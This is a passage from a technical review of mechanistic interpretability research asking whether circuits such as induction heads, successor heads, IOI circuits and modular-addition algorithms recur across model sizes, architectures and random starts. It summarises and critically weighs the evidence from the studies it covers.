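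These results show that a type of head recurs and forms at a similar time. They provide much less evidence about what the heads do in the large models. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads more than 50,000 times, but none in the full-scale models. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so two changes could seem simultaneous even if one came well before the other.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues from continuity that induction heads play the same role in large models as in small ones. If the mechanism changed at some size, the change should show up in the paper's measurements, and it doesn't. The paper also describes how this argument could fail. Larger models have more heads, so they have room for kinds of composition that small models don't. If those kinds form at the same time as the induction heads, they could be responsible for most of a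 large model's improvement in in-context learning, and the curves would look the same.

### Induction heads matter less in larger models

Later ablation experiments showed a roughly similar change. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten solved examples of a task and one unsolved case. The researchers ablated 1% to 20% of a model's heads, starting with those that scored highest for one of the two types, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks.

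Because the two scores are correlated, the researchers repeated the experiment, this time leaving the top 2% of function vector heads intact when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

In the smallest model, induction heads and function vector heads were about equally important. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads still reduced it a lot. The difference between the two types grew with model size.

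Induction heads appeared in every model, and their induction scores hardly changed with size, but how much they contributed to learning from examples did change. Finding induction heads in every model therefore doesn't show that the models all use the same circuit to learn from examples.

This is consistent with the measurements from 2022, because the two studies define learning from context differently. When it was measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although their advantage shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues' figure of 0.4 nats could therefore stay constant across model sizes even if the way models learn a task from examples changes.

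Function vector scores, however, show no clear relation to model size. They are very low both in the smallest Pythia model and in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The evidence that these heads matter more in larger models comes only from the ablations.

### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for a different type of head, one that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". Their test uses the weights instead of the attention pattern. For each head they compute

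$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_1(W_E)$$

This is the head's OV circuit with the first MLP block, $\mathrm{MLP}_1$, inserted after the token vectors. The column of $M$ for "Monday" lists how much the head would raise the score of each possible next token if it attended only to "Monday". The head passes the test for "Monday" if the column's value for "Tuesday" is larger than its value for any other day. Gould and colleagues call it a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, which include numbers, months and letters.

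"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads In The Wild" reports successor heads, which map an item in a sequence to the next one (such as "Monday" to "Tuesday"), in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. But a model can lack a type of head that smaller and larger models in the same family have. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL each have a successor head, while GPT-2 Large, which lies between them in size, has none that passes the paper's test for one.

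Because $M$ follows a path through the network, the test covers a small part of the wiring, from the first MLP block to the head's values and from the head to the output. It doesn't cover what makes the head attend to "Monday".

Gould and colleagues also studied how the head in Pythia-1.4b represents position in a sequence. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found ten features that roughly correspond to the last digit of a number, so that "2", "32" and "172" share a feature. They trained a linear classifier to read the last digit from number tokens, and it also gave the right position for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as month names and Roman numerals. In some cases, swapping features changed the head's output. For example, replacing the feature for five with the one for seven in "fifth" made the head produce "eighth".

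For swaps towards a higher digit, this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. It did not work for days or letters. The researchers saw similar features in Pythia-2.8b and in a retrained copy of GPT-2 medium. This is good evidence that the features recur across a few models, but it covers much less than the full range from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

The evidence that the successor head matters also comes from one model, Pythia-1.4b. On 64 prompts containing numbered lists, the head contributed more to the correct next item than any other head. Its importance needs checking in each model because Xu's ablations, described earlier, show that a head with the right properties can still be unimportant to the task.

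### Four tasks in the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested an algorithm as well as types of head. They used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens and have 154 saved checkpoints each. The four tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), completing a date with a later year (greater-than), subject–verb agreement, and gendered pronouns. The pronoun task tests whether the model prefers "he" to "she" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't".

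The researchers scored the edges with EAP-IG at each checkpoint of the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. For the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, they only measured how well the models did the tasks, because of the compute needed to extract circuits.

Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens, and all except the smallest ended with about the same performance. On IOI, the models between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned only about as fast as Pythia-160m.

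The relevant heads developed at similar times too. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while or just before the models improved on IOI. Tigges and colleagues rescaled each model's scores over its own training, so the scores show when a type of head developed but not whether larger models have more of it. More recently, Xu found that previous-token and induction heads formed within the first 0.3–2% of training tokens in three models of about a billion parameters.

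### Three measures of the IOI algorithm

To compare algorithms, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the IOI circuit of Pythia-160m at the end of training. Its main steps resemble those in GPT-2 small. They then measured the share of each step that the same types of head account for in the other models and at other checkpoints.

Each measure is a ratio. If $R$ is the part of the circuit that receives the information, then

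$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect, through } R, \text{ of ablating the expected heads}}{\text{effect, through } R, \text{ of ablating every head that could affect } R}$$

Suppose that removing the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and that removing the signals from all earlier heads lowers it by 2.0. The S-inhibition heads' share is then 1.2/2.0, or 60%.

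| Step | Expected heads | Receiver $R$ | Share in models from 160M to 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | Name mover and copy suppression | The output | Above 70% |
| Directing attention | S-inhibition | Name movers | Generally above 50% |
| Detecting the repetition | Induction and duplicate token | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

The shares were high in every model tested and stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. Pythia-70m is not included because it never learns the task.

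These measures test which types of head feed which, as well as whether certain heads are present. They show that S-inhibition heads influence the answer through the name movers. This coarse description of the wiring is the study's strongest evidence that an algorithm recurs. It agrees with Sun and Toneva's finding, reached by a quite different method, that Pythia models of different sizes have similar representations for IOI.

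The measures combine all heads of one type, so they don't show whether each name mover receives its signal from one S-inhibition head or several. They also use the absolute size of effects, which discards the sign. Tigges and colleagues checked the direction separately for the S-inhibition heads, requiring that removing the position information from these heads' signal make the name movers attend less to the right name and more to the repeated one.

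The criteria for the types are also rather loose, which raises the shares by allowing more heads to count as expected. A head counts as a name mover if it has a direct effect on the answer and copies names in more than 10% of trials. The name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small succeeded in over 95% of trials on a similar test. A head that detects the repetition only has to have an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, although the researchers also inspected these heads' attention patterns.

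Finally, a share of 50% or 60% means that heads of other types also have a substantial effect. Two models could both reach 60% with completely different types of heads responsible for the other 40%.

### Differences within the same algorithm

Pythia-160m detects the repeated name using induction heads but not duplicate token heads, while the larger models use both. A researcher who assumed that a larger model had the same circuit as Pythia-160m would get this step right but miss some of the heads that perform it.

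The copy suppression heads differ between families. A head of this type attends to an earlier word that the model already considers likely to come next, and lowers its logit. To measure this, researchers ablate everything the head does except the suppression and compare the damage with that from ablating the whole head:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{whole head ablated}}}$$

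Each $D$ is the KL divergence from the normal model's predictions. If the two divergences are 0.03 and 0.10, suppression accounts for 70% of the head's effect.

By the time these heads act in IOI, both names are already likely predictions. In GPT-2 small, the heads mainly make "Mary", the correct name, less likely, which hurts performance. In the Pythia models, they help by making "John", which occurs more often in the sentence, less likely. Although the heads follow the same general rule in both families, it would be wrong to predict from GPT-2 small that ablating them would improve Pythia's answers.

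Individual heads can also change roles during training. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 (both numbered from zero) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 9 in layer 5 was the main successor head for most of training, then lost this function near the end as head 0 in layer 11 took on more of it. The model's performance stayed steady. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help explain the steady performance, but they did not investigate how the model rebalances.

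A list of numbered heads can therefore become outdated as one model trains, even if the description of the circuit by role still holds. This is a reason to compare roles rather than specific heads across sizes. Some differences between two sizes may also be of the same kind as those between two checkpoints of one model.

### Larger models have larger circuits

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. For each task, Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of nodes in each model's circuit over its checkpoints and correlated this average with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. They suggest that larger models spread each role over more heads instead of giving each head a more specialised role.

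These correlations are uncertain because each is based on only six Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. With so few data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the correlation for the greater-than task does. The trend is more credible because it goes in the same direction in all four tasks, but the tasks are not independent tests because they use the same six models.

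The copying circuits of Makou and colleagues are consistent with this result when measured by number of edges. They contain roughly 400 edges in Pythia-70m and 2,000 to 2,600 in Pythia-1.4b. Their share of the model's edges falls from 29–32% to 2.5–3.2% because the larger model has about 60 times as many edges in total.

The number of edges in a circuit may depend more on how many heads a model has than on how many parameters. Pythia-410m has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia-1.4b, and its copying circuit had about 3,500 edges, more than the larger model's. The search threshold differed between models, though, which could explain part of this difference.

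Tigges and colleagues also compared circuits from successive checkpoints and found that the set of nodes changed less in larger models. Makou and colleagues found that circuits from repeated searches shared fewer edges in larger models. These findings are compatible because a circuit can keep the same heads through training while repeated searches find different, nearly interchangeable connections between them.

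### An abrupt change in Qwen2.5

The differences found in Pythia are gradual. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a sudden one in Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. The tasks studied included IOI and factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time and also a whole layer at a time.

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
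|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 24 | 28 | 28 |
| Layer of the most important head for facts | 5th | 1st | 1st |
| Fall in accuracy on facts without attention in the 1st layer | 36.4% | 97.2% | 92.8% |
| Layer of the most important head for IOI | 24th | 1st | 1st |

On both tasks, the most important head is in a later layer in the smallest model and in the first layer in the two larger ones. Venkatesh calls the change in factual recall a phase transition. The change occurs somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but three model sizes are too few to show how sharp it is. The paper is also inconsistent about how many ablations it takes to break factual recall in the smallest model, giving eight in the text and one in the results table.

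It is also doubtful that the first layer contains the circuit for either task. Recalling a capital city and choosing between two names have little in common, yet the model fails at both when the first layer's attention heads are removed. Every later layer depends on what the first layer writes to the residual stream, so removing those heads may damage the model as a whole. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that the first layer is unusually important, but not that its importance is specific to these tasks. A better control would be to measure how ablating the first layer's heads affects the model on ordinary text.

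Venkatesh attributes the concentrated damage to the design of Qwen2.5, in which groups of heads share keys and values, so disabling one shared set affects the whole group. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. The number of ablations needed to destroy induction rose from 22 in Pythia-1.4b to 28 in Pythia-6.9b, and from two in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to six in both larger ones.

Venkatesh found no functioning induction circuit in Pythia-160m, but Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in that model, and Makou and colleagues extracted accurate copying circuits from it. Until someone repeats the Qwen2.5 experiments with other kinds of ablation, they are stronger evidence that a model's most fragile point moves with size than that its algorithm changes.

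### Sharing between languages

Size can also affect how many tasks a circuit serves. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time. These features activated a feature for largeness, and the model then expressed that idea in the language of the question.

The proportion of features shared between languages grows with model size, and is more than twice as high in Claude Haiku 3.5 as in a smaller model. A researcher who studied only the smaller model would find a larger proportion of features that serve a single language, and might expect a larger model to have a separate circuit for each language. The comparison doesn't show whether the shared features have the same connections in both models.

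### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Researchers can compare a circuit across sizes only if the small models can do the task. This restricts the evidence to easy tasks, which may be the ones with only one simple solution.

Suppose that a task has two solutions, one that needs 4 heads and another that needs 40. A small model has room only for the first, but a large model could use either. If researchers study only tasks with one solution, they will find that models of every size use it, but they can't conclude from this that models would also match on tasks with several solutions. Tigges and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and think it quite likely that harder tasks, which small models cannot do and which allow more solutions, would show different trends.

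The IOI task seems to have more than one solution, which partly answers this worry. Copy suppression heads help in Pythia and hurt in GPT-2, and Sun and Toneva found that the two families represent the task differently. So the task alone didn't force the Pythia models to agree with each other. But those models also share a design and training data, and either could favour the same solution at every size. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that an IOI circuit found in a small Pythia model will reappear in a larger one than that circuits reappear across sizes in general.

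Learning from examples gives the opposite result. It is a broader ability than IOI, and models can do it with at least two types of attention head, whose balance shifts as models grow. This is consistent with the idea that circuits vary more across sizes when a task has more solutions, but a single case cannot establish that rule.

Some abilities are missing from small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. They scored three Chinchilla models both by the letter each chose and by the answer text to which each assigned the highest probability.

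| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model can identify some correct answers when scored on their text, but it cannot match an answer to its letter. The smaller models have no circuit for that step, so nobody can test whether it recurs in the largest model.

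The existing methods worked at Chinchilla's size. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct positive contributions to the right letter. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the outputs of these 45 with their outputs on a prompt with a different correct answer, the model mostly switched to that answer's letter. The 45 include "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Earlier heads, called content gatherers, collect information from the text of the right answer and feed it into the queries of the correct letter heads.

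The researchers found it harder to say what this information is. On ordinary questions, they could compress the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without hurting performance. These dimensions seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "second". But when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of the signal must be specific to the usual letters.

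Lieberum and colleagues therefore showed that the search methods carry over to a large model, but not that a circuit does. They suspect that the smaller models fail at multiple-choice questions because such questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for them. If so, training a small model on more of these questions would make it possible to compare it directly with the large one.

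In these studies, the evidence from models above 10 billion parameters consists of head scores at 13 billion, learning curves and a test of weights at 12 billion, and the partial circuit in Chinchilla. None of the studies compares a circuit in a model that large with the circuit for the same task in a smaller model.

A more demanding experiment would use a task with several known solutions, so that agreement between sizes is not guaranteed. Sun and Toneva's number-list task would be suitable, because a program can solve it either by sorting or by looking for duplicates. Researchers could train ordinary transformers of several sizes on it, without steering them towards either method, and see which one each size learns. The models wouldn't need to be very large.

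## Do circuits reappear when the architecture, the training data or the random start changes?

Two models of different sizes usually differ in more than size. The Pythia models share their training data, but each starts from its own random weights and has its own arrangement of layers and heads. Models from different families also differ in training data and design. Venkatesh attributed part of the difference between Qwen2.5 and Pythia to the way Qwen's heads share keys and values. A difference between models of two sizes is therefore evidence about the effect of size only if models of the same size differ less from each other.

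### A different random start

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing one and then another is always equivalent to a single operation from the set. One example is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Given two shuffles $a$ and $b$, the network has to output $ab$, the single shuffle with the same effect as both.

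The networks solve this with representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every element so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements:

1. The embeddings look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The neurons multiply them, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
3. The output scores each candidate $c$ by the trace of $\rho(ab)\,\rho(c)^{-1}$, which is largest when $c = ab$.

The simplest useful representation of the card shuffles assigns +1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. If $a$ is odd and $b$ is even, their values multiply to −1, so the answer is one of the 60 odd shuffles. A larger representation assigns a different 4 × 4 matrix to each of the 120 shuffles. Several other representations also distinguish all the shuffles, so the network could use any of them.

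Chughtai and colleagues tested MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random starts each, and found this algorithm in every network. In the network they studied most closely, the two representations just described explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and deleting the rest did not change the loss. But different networks learned different representations. Over 50 random starts on the card task, those two were the most common, three others appeared less often, and a six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. Transformers learned fewer than MLPs, although they had more parameters.

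The paper describes this as evidence for "weak universality" (the same principles recur across networks) and against "strong universality" (the same features and circuits recur). Ablation results from one network may therefore not hold in another. Removing the 4 × 4 representation from the main network's neurons raised its loss from almost zero to 7.55, far worse than guessing, but the same ablation would have no effect on a network that had learned a different representation.

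A random start doesn't always make every representation equally likely. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that it is equally likely to select any non-trivial representation if the group's symmetries can turn each one into any other. Addition modulo a prime number should meet this condition. The card shuffles don't, because no symmetry turns a single number into a 4 × 4 matrix, so the unequal counts are consistent with the proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how the odds depend on a network's width and on weight decay, which penalises large weights during training.

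### The clock and the pizza

Addition modulo $n$ is arithmetic on a clock face with $n$ hours. Each of its representations places the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi k a/n$, where the whole number $k$ is called the frequency. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can differ even in how they use the circle.

The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles. To do this, a network has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other, and attention can supply the multiplication. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points and doubles its angle. Doubling requires only absolute values, because

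$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. The table works through three sums on a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, where each hour is 30°.

| Sum | Angles | Clock: angles added | Pizza: angle of midpoint | Midpoint's distance from centre | Pizza: angle doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 90°, 150° | 240°, so 8 | 120° | 0.87 | 240°, so 8 |
| 10 + 3 | 300°, 90° | 390° = 30°, so 1 | 15° | 0.26 | 30°, so 1 |
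| 1 + 7 | 30°, 210° | 240°, so 8 | None | 0 | No answer |

The pizza algorithm fails on 1 + 7 because the two numbers lie opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. The sum 2 + 8 has the same midpoint but a different answer. This weakness also appears in the logits. With $w = 2\pi k/n$, the logit for candidate $c$ is

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

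The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues, using $n = 59$, found that a one-layer transformer with constant attention behaved like the pizza algorithm. It was 32.8% accurate with only one of its circles and 91.4% accurate with three. When they isolated a circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. An ordinary one-layer transformer behaved like the clock algorithm and was 100% accurate with three circles. They then mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions while keeping the task the same. Networks with little ordinary attention tended towards the pizza algorithm. Those with more tended towards the clock, though wider networks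 needed more of it to do so.

These two algorithms account for a minority of the networks. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The paper doesn't explain how the others work, though some had perfect accuracy. The explanation of the pizza algorithm is also incomplete, according to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), because the researchers tried every input to confirm that the MLP doubles the angle but didn't work out how its neurons do it.

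### Two algorithms or one?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. If they are 3 and 10, for example, the number is 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets.

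Cosines can narrow down the candidates in a similar way. In this invented case, a network adds modulo 12 with frequencies 3 and 5:

| Candidate minus right answer | Score from frequency 3 | Score from frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 or 8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 or 7 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 or 10 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Anything else | 0 or −1 | 0 or less | 0 or less |

Frequency 3 divides 12, so its cosine gives the highest score to the right answer and the two numbers 4 and 8 places away, which together form an exact coset. Frequency 5 shares no factor with 12, and its cosine gives high scores to a looser set, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Only the right answer scores highly on both. The clock and pizza formulas each end in such a cosine, so both fit this description.

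The paper also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks $m$ of them at random, the right answer leads every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of the maximum score, with probability at least $\rho$ (here a probability, not a matrix), provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For a lead of 10% with 90% probability, this gives 5 frequencies for $n = 59$ and only 9 for $n = 5{,}900$. In trained MLPs, clock models and pizza models, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of $n$. The researchers also replaced neurons with fitted sine curves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy stayed at 100% under most training settings.

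Dashiell Stander's team re-examined networks trained on permutations, which are like card shuffles. They found circuits built from cosets, such as all the shuffles that put the same card on top, instead of the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had described. McCracken and colleagues see this as the same strategy that networks use for modular addition. They have not tested the many groups in between, so the claim remains a conjecture for groups in general.

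This reply doesn't show that the clock and the pizza are the same circuit. The paper compares them to two programs that search a graph by the same method but store their data differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock, as first described, does not arise naturally. They downloaded one of the original clock networks and looked at groups of neurons that share a frequency. The inputs to these neurons formed the same disc as in a pizza network, with two directions explaining over 99% of the variation. Adding two points on a circle produces this disc.

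They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers each neuron responds to most. The distributions of these pairs differed by 0.034 between networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention, on a measure that is zero for identical distributions. Both differed by 0.17 to 0.20 from the distribution for an MLP that receives the two numbers separately.

The two designs are less alike in gradient symmetricity, a measure Zhong and colleagues proposed to test whether the two inputs affect the output in the same way, as they do in the pizza algorithm. The distance between the designs on this measure was 0.78, although some individual networks overlapped. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two are very close under all metrics, but this result doesn't support so strong a claim. They also found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention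 contain a term that depends on both numbers jointly, as if attention were doing a little of the clock algorithm's multiplication.

Whether these circuits are universal therefore depends on how specifically we describe them. "The network combines several periodic signals to choose the answer" fits all the designs in the two replies. "The network averages two points and doubles the angle" fits one design well and the other partly. "The network uses frequencies 3, 17 and 44" fits one trained network, and training from another random start usually gives different frequencies. Only this last description identifies which directions to ablate, but it is the least likely to hold for other networks.

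### A different model family

Language models from different families differ in data, design and random start all at once. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which all six answered with at least 98% accuracy. They corrupted each prompt by swapping the two numbers, then patched each head's output at the last token and scored how much of the original answer this restored. In the Qwen models, they then measured the connections between important heads.

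| Model | Score of top head | Score of second head | Strongest connection found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | Not tested |

In all four Qwen models, one or two heads past the middle of the network seem to write the result of the comparison. When Bhardia and colleagues plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" were mixed just before the layer containing these heads and clearly separated just after it. Pushing a head's output along its main direction shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No", and often reversed the answer. The prompts were already separated two layers before the top head in Llama and seven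 layers before it in Gemma, so that head probably amplifies a result that other components have computed. The researchers conclude that the circuit is consistent within Qwen but doesn't carry over to other families.

The head scores support this less well than the plots do. The paper says that no head stands out in Llama or Gemma, but the gap between the top two heads is larger in Llama than in Qwen2.5-7B. The plots show only two directions, so they can miss information that varies along a third. Family also isn't the only difference, because Llama and Gemma are the largest of the six models and the only ones labelled as instruction-tuned. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because Qwen2.5-7B is nearly as large as Llama.

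Consistency within Qwen also depends on the level of detail compared. The models share a type of head and its rough position, but only part of the wiring. In Qwen2.5-3B, a head in layer 20 feeds both important heads in layer 24. One of those two heads feeds a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other feeds a neuron that promotes "No". Qwen3-1.7B has a similar fork, but its connections to the neurons are more spread out, and Qwen3-4B has only one important head in the corresponding layer. The strength of the strongest connection varies twentyfold across the four models.

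Other comparisons between model families also show differences. Xu found that different types of head mattered in three models with about a billion active parameters each, and Sun and Toneva found different representations for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 and Pythia.

### The same code in two models

*What, Where, and How* separates the effect of the model from that of the input by testing each of two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on both Python and Rust. The inputs cover 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports. For each concept, the study finds the neurons that respond to every prompt containing it, then excludes those that also respond when the keyword appears outside its usual role, for example in a comment. The concept's score is the fraction of neurons that remain. If 200 neurons respond to every "for" loop and 150 of them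 also respond to the word "for" in a comment, the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

The two models largely agreed on which concepts have neurons of their own. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. They disagreed about where these neurons are:

| | Qwen (28 layers) | DeepSeek (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where concept scores peak | About 17 (Rust) and 19 (Python) | 6–7 (both languages) |
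| Average overlap between Python and Rust neurons | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The peak moved by more than ten layers between models but hardly moved between languages. The overlap in the last row comes from seven pairs of equivalent constructs, such as Python's "import" and Rust's "use". DeepSeek had more shared neurons for all seven pairs.

The study calls these sets of neurons circuits but didn't measure the connections between the neurons, so it can't show whether those connections are the same in both models. Simple classifiers could distinguish a concept from a mere keyword with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the peaks don't mark the layer where a concept first becomes available. The study also used the same fixed threshold to count neurons as active in both models, so a difference in the typical size of their activations could shift the peaks. Ablation offers some support,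 though only for Python in Qwen, where four of the seven concepts with reported results passed the test clearly, two passed narrowly and one failed.

### From transformers to Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares two language models that have different architectures but were trained on the same data, split into tokens the same way. One is Pythia-160m, and the other is a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, which has no attention heads. Mamba reads text in order and updates a fixed-size memory, called its state, at each token. Before each update, a short convolution mixes the current token with the few before it.

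The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models. For each feature in Pythia, they found the most closely correlated feature in Mamba over a million tokens. They repeated this with a Pythia model trained from another random start, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
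| A second set of autoencoders for the same model | 0.81 |
| Pythia from another random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

A new random start lowered the average by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.02. The comparison slightly favoured Mamba, which has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many features to choose from. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. More complex features matched less well, even between the two Pythia models. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba, so comparing neurons instead of features would have suggested that the models had almost nothing in common.

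Wang, Ge and colleagues then used path patching to find the induction circuit in Mamba. Suppose the text contains "lamp river stone" and "lamp" appears again later:

| Step | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Link "lamp" to "river" | A previous-token head copies "lamp" to the position of "river" | The convolution in layer 17 combines "lamp" and "river" at the position of "stone" |
| Store the link | In the keys and values at "river" | In the state of layer 17 |
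| Use it at the second "lamp" | An induction head attends to "river" and copies it | The model retrieves "river" from the state |

Mamba stores the link one token later than a transformer does, although it could in principle store it at "river". The researchers saw the same delay in an early look at IOI and don't know why it happens.

They conclude that both models implement the same algorithm, but they describe the comparison as qualitative. Whether the models share a circuit depends on how the circuit is defined. A definition that requires K-composition excludes Mamba, which has no attention heads. Defining the circuit as a part that joins neighbouring tokens and feeds a part that looks up an earlier match includes both models and still specifies some of the wiring. A purely behavioural definition would also include both, but it would leave out the joining step.

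### Curve detectors in other vision networks

Curve detectors are among the oldest examples of universality. Olah and colleagues saw them in four convolutional networks, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports them in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention. The evidence in vision transformers comes from measuring how strongly each feature responded to generated images of curves at many angles.

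No one yet seems to have compared in detail the weights behind InceptionV1's curve detectors with those in a second network. *Curve Circuits* (2021) confirmed across many angles and radii that the handmade curve neurons described earlier respond much like InceptionV1's own, which is strong evidence, but only about that network. Chughtai and colleagues credit the 2020 work by Olah and colleagues with showing that the circuits behind curve detectors are also analogous across models, but Olah and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal.

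Such a comparison would first need a complete list of the detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find detectors for several orientations that no single neuron covers. A researcher who compared only neurons might mistake these gaps for a difference between two networks. A vision transformer's weights could not literally match InceptionV1's, because the transformer would have to combine information from different patches through attention instead of grids of weights. The jointly trained dictionaries described earlier could help match the features, but researchers would still have to test the connections.

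### Which changes a circuit survives

| What changes | What remains recognisable | What changes or remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | The general algorithm | Which representations or frequencies the network uses, and how many |
| Strength of attention, in modular addition | Periodic signals that vote for the answer | How the network combines the two inputs, at least in part |
| Size and version, within Qwen | Late heads that write the result of a comparison | Number of heads and strength of connections |
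| Model family | Which code concepts have their own neurons | Their layers; for comparing numbers, whether a few heads do the work |
| Transformer to Mamba, same data | Many features, and the steps of induction | The components, and the position where the model stores the link |
| Type of vision network | Responses to curves | Whether the weights match |

A larger change in architecture does not always leave less in common. Induction appeared in both transformers and Mamba, while the circuit for comparing numbers seemed to change between two families of transformers, Llama and Gemma. However, these comparisons used different tasks and different standards. Researchers looked for matching steps in Mamba, but for matching attention heads in Llama and Gemma. Mamba has no attention heads, so it could not have met the second standard.

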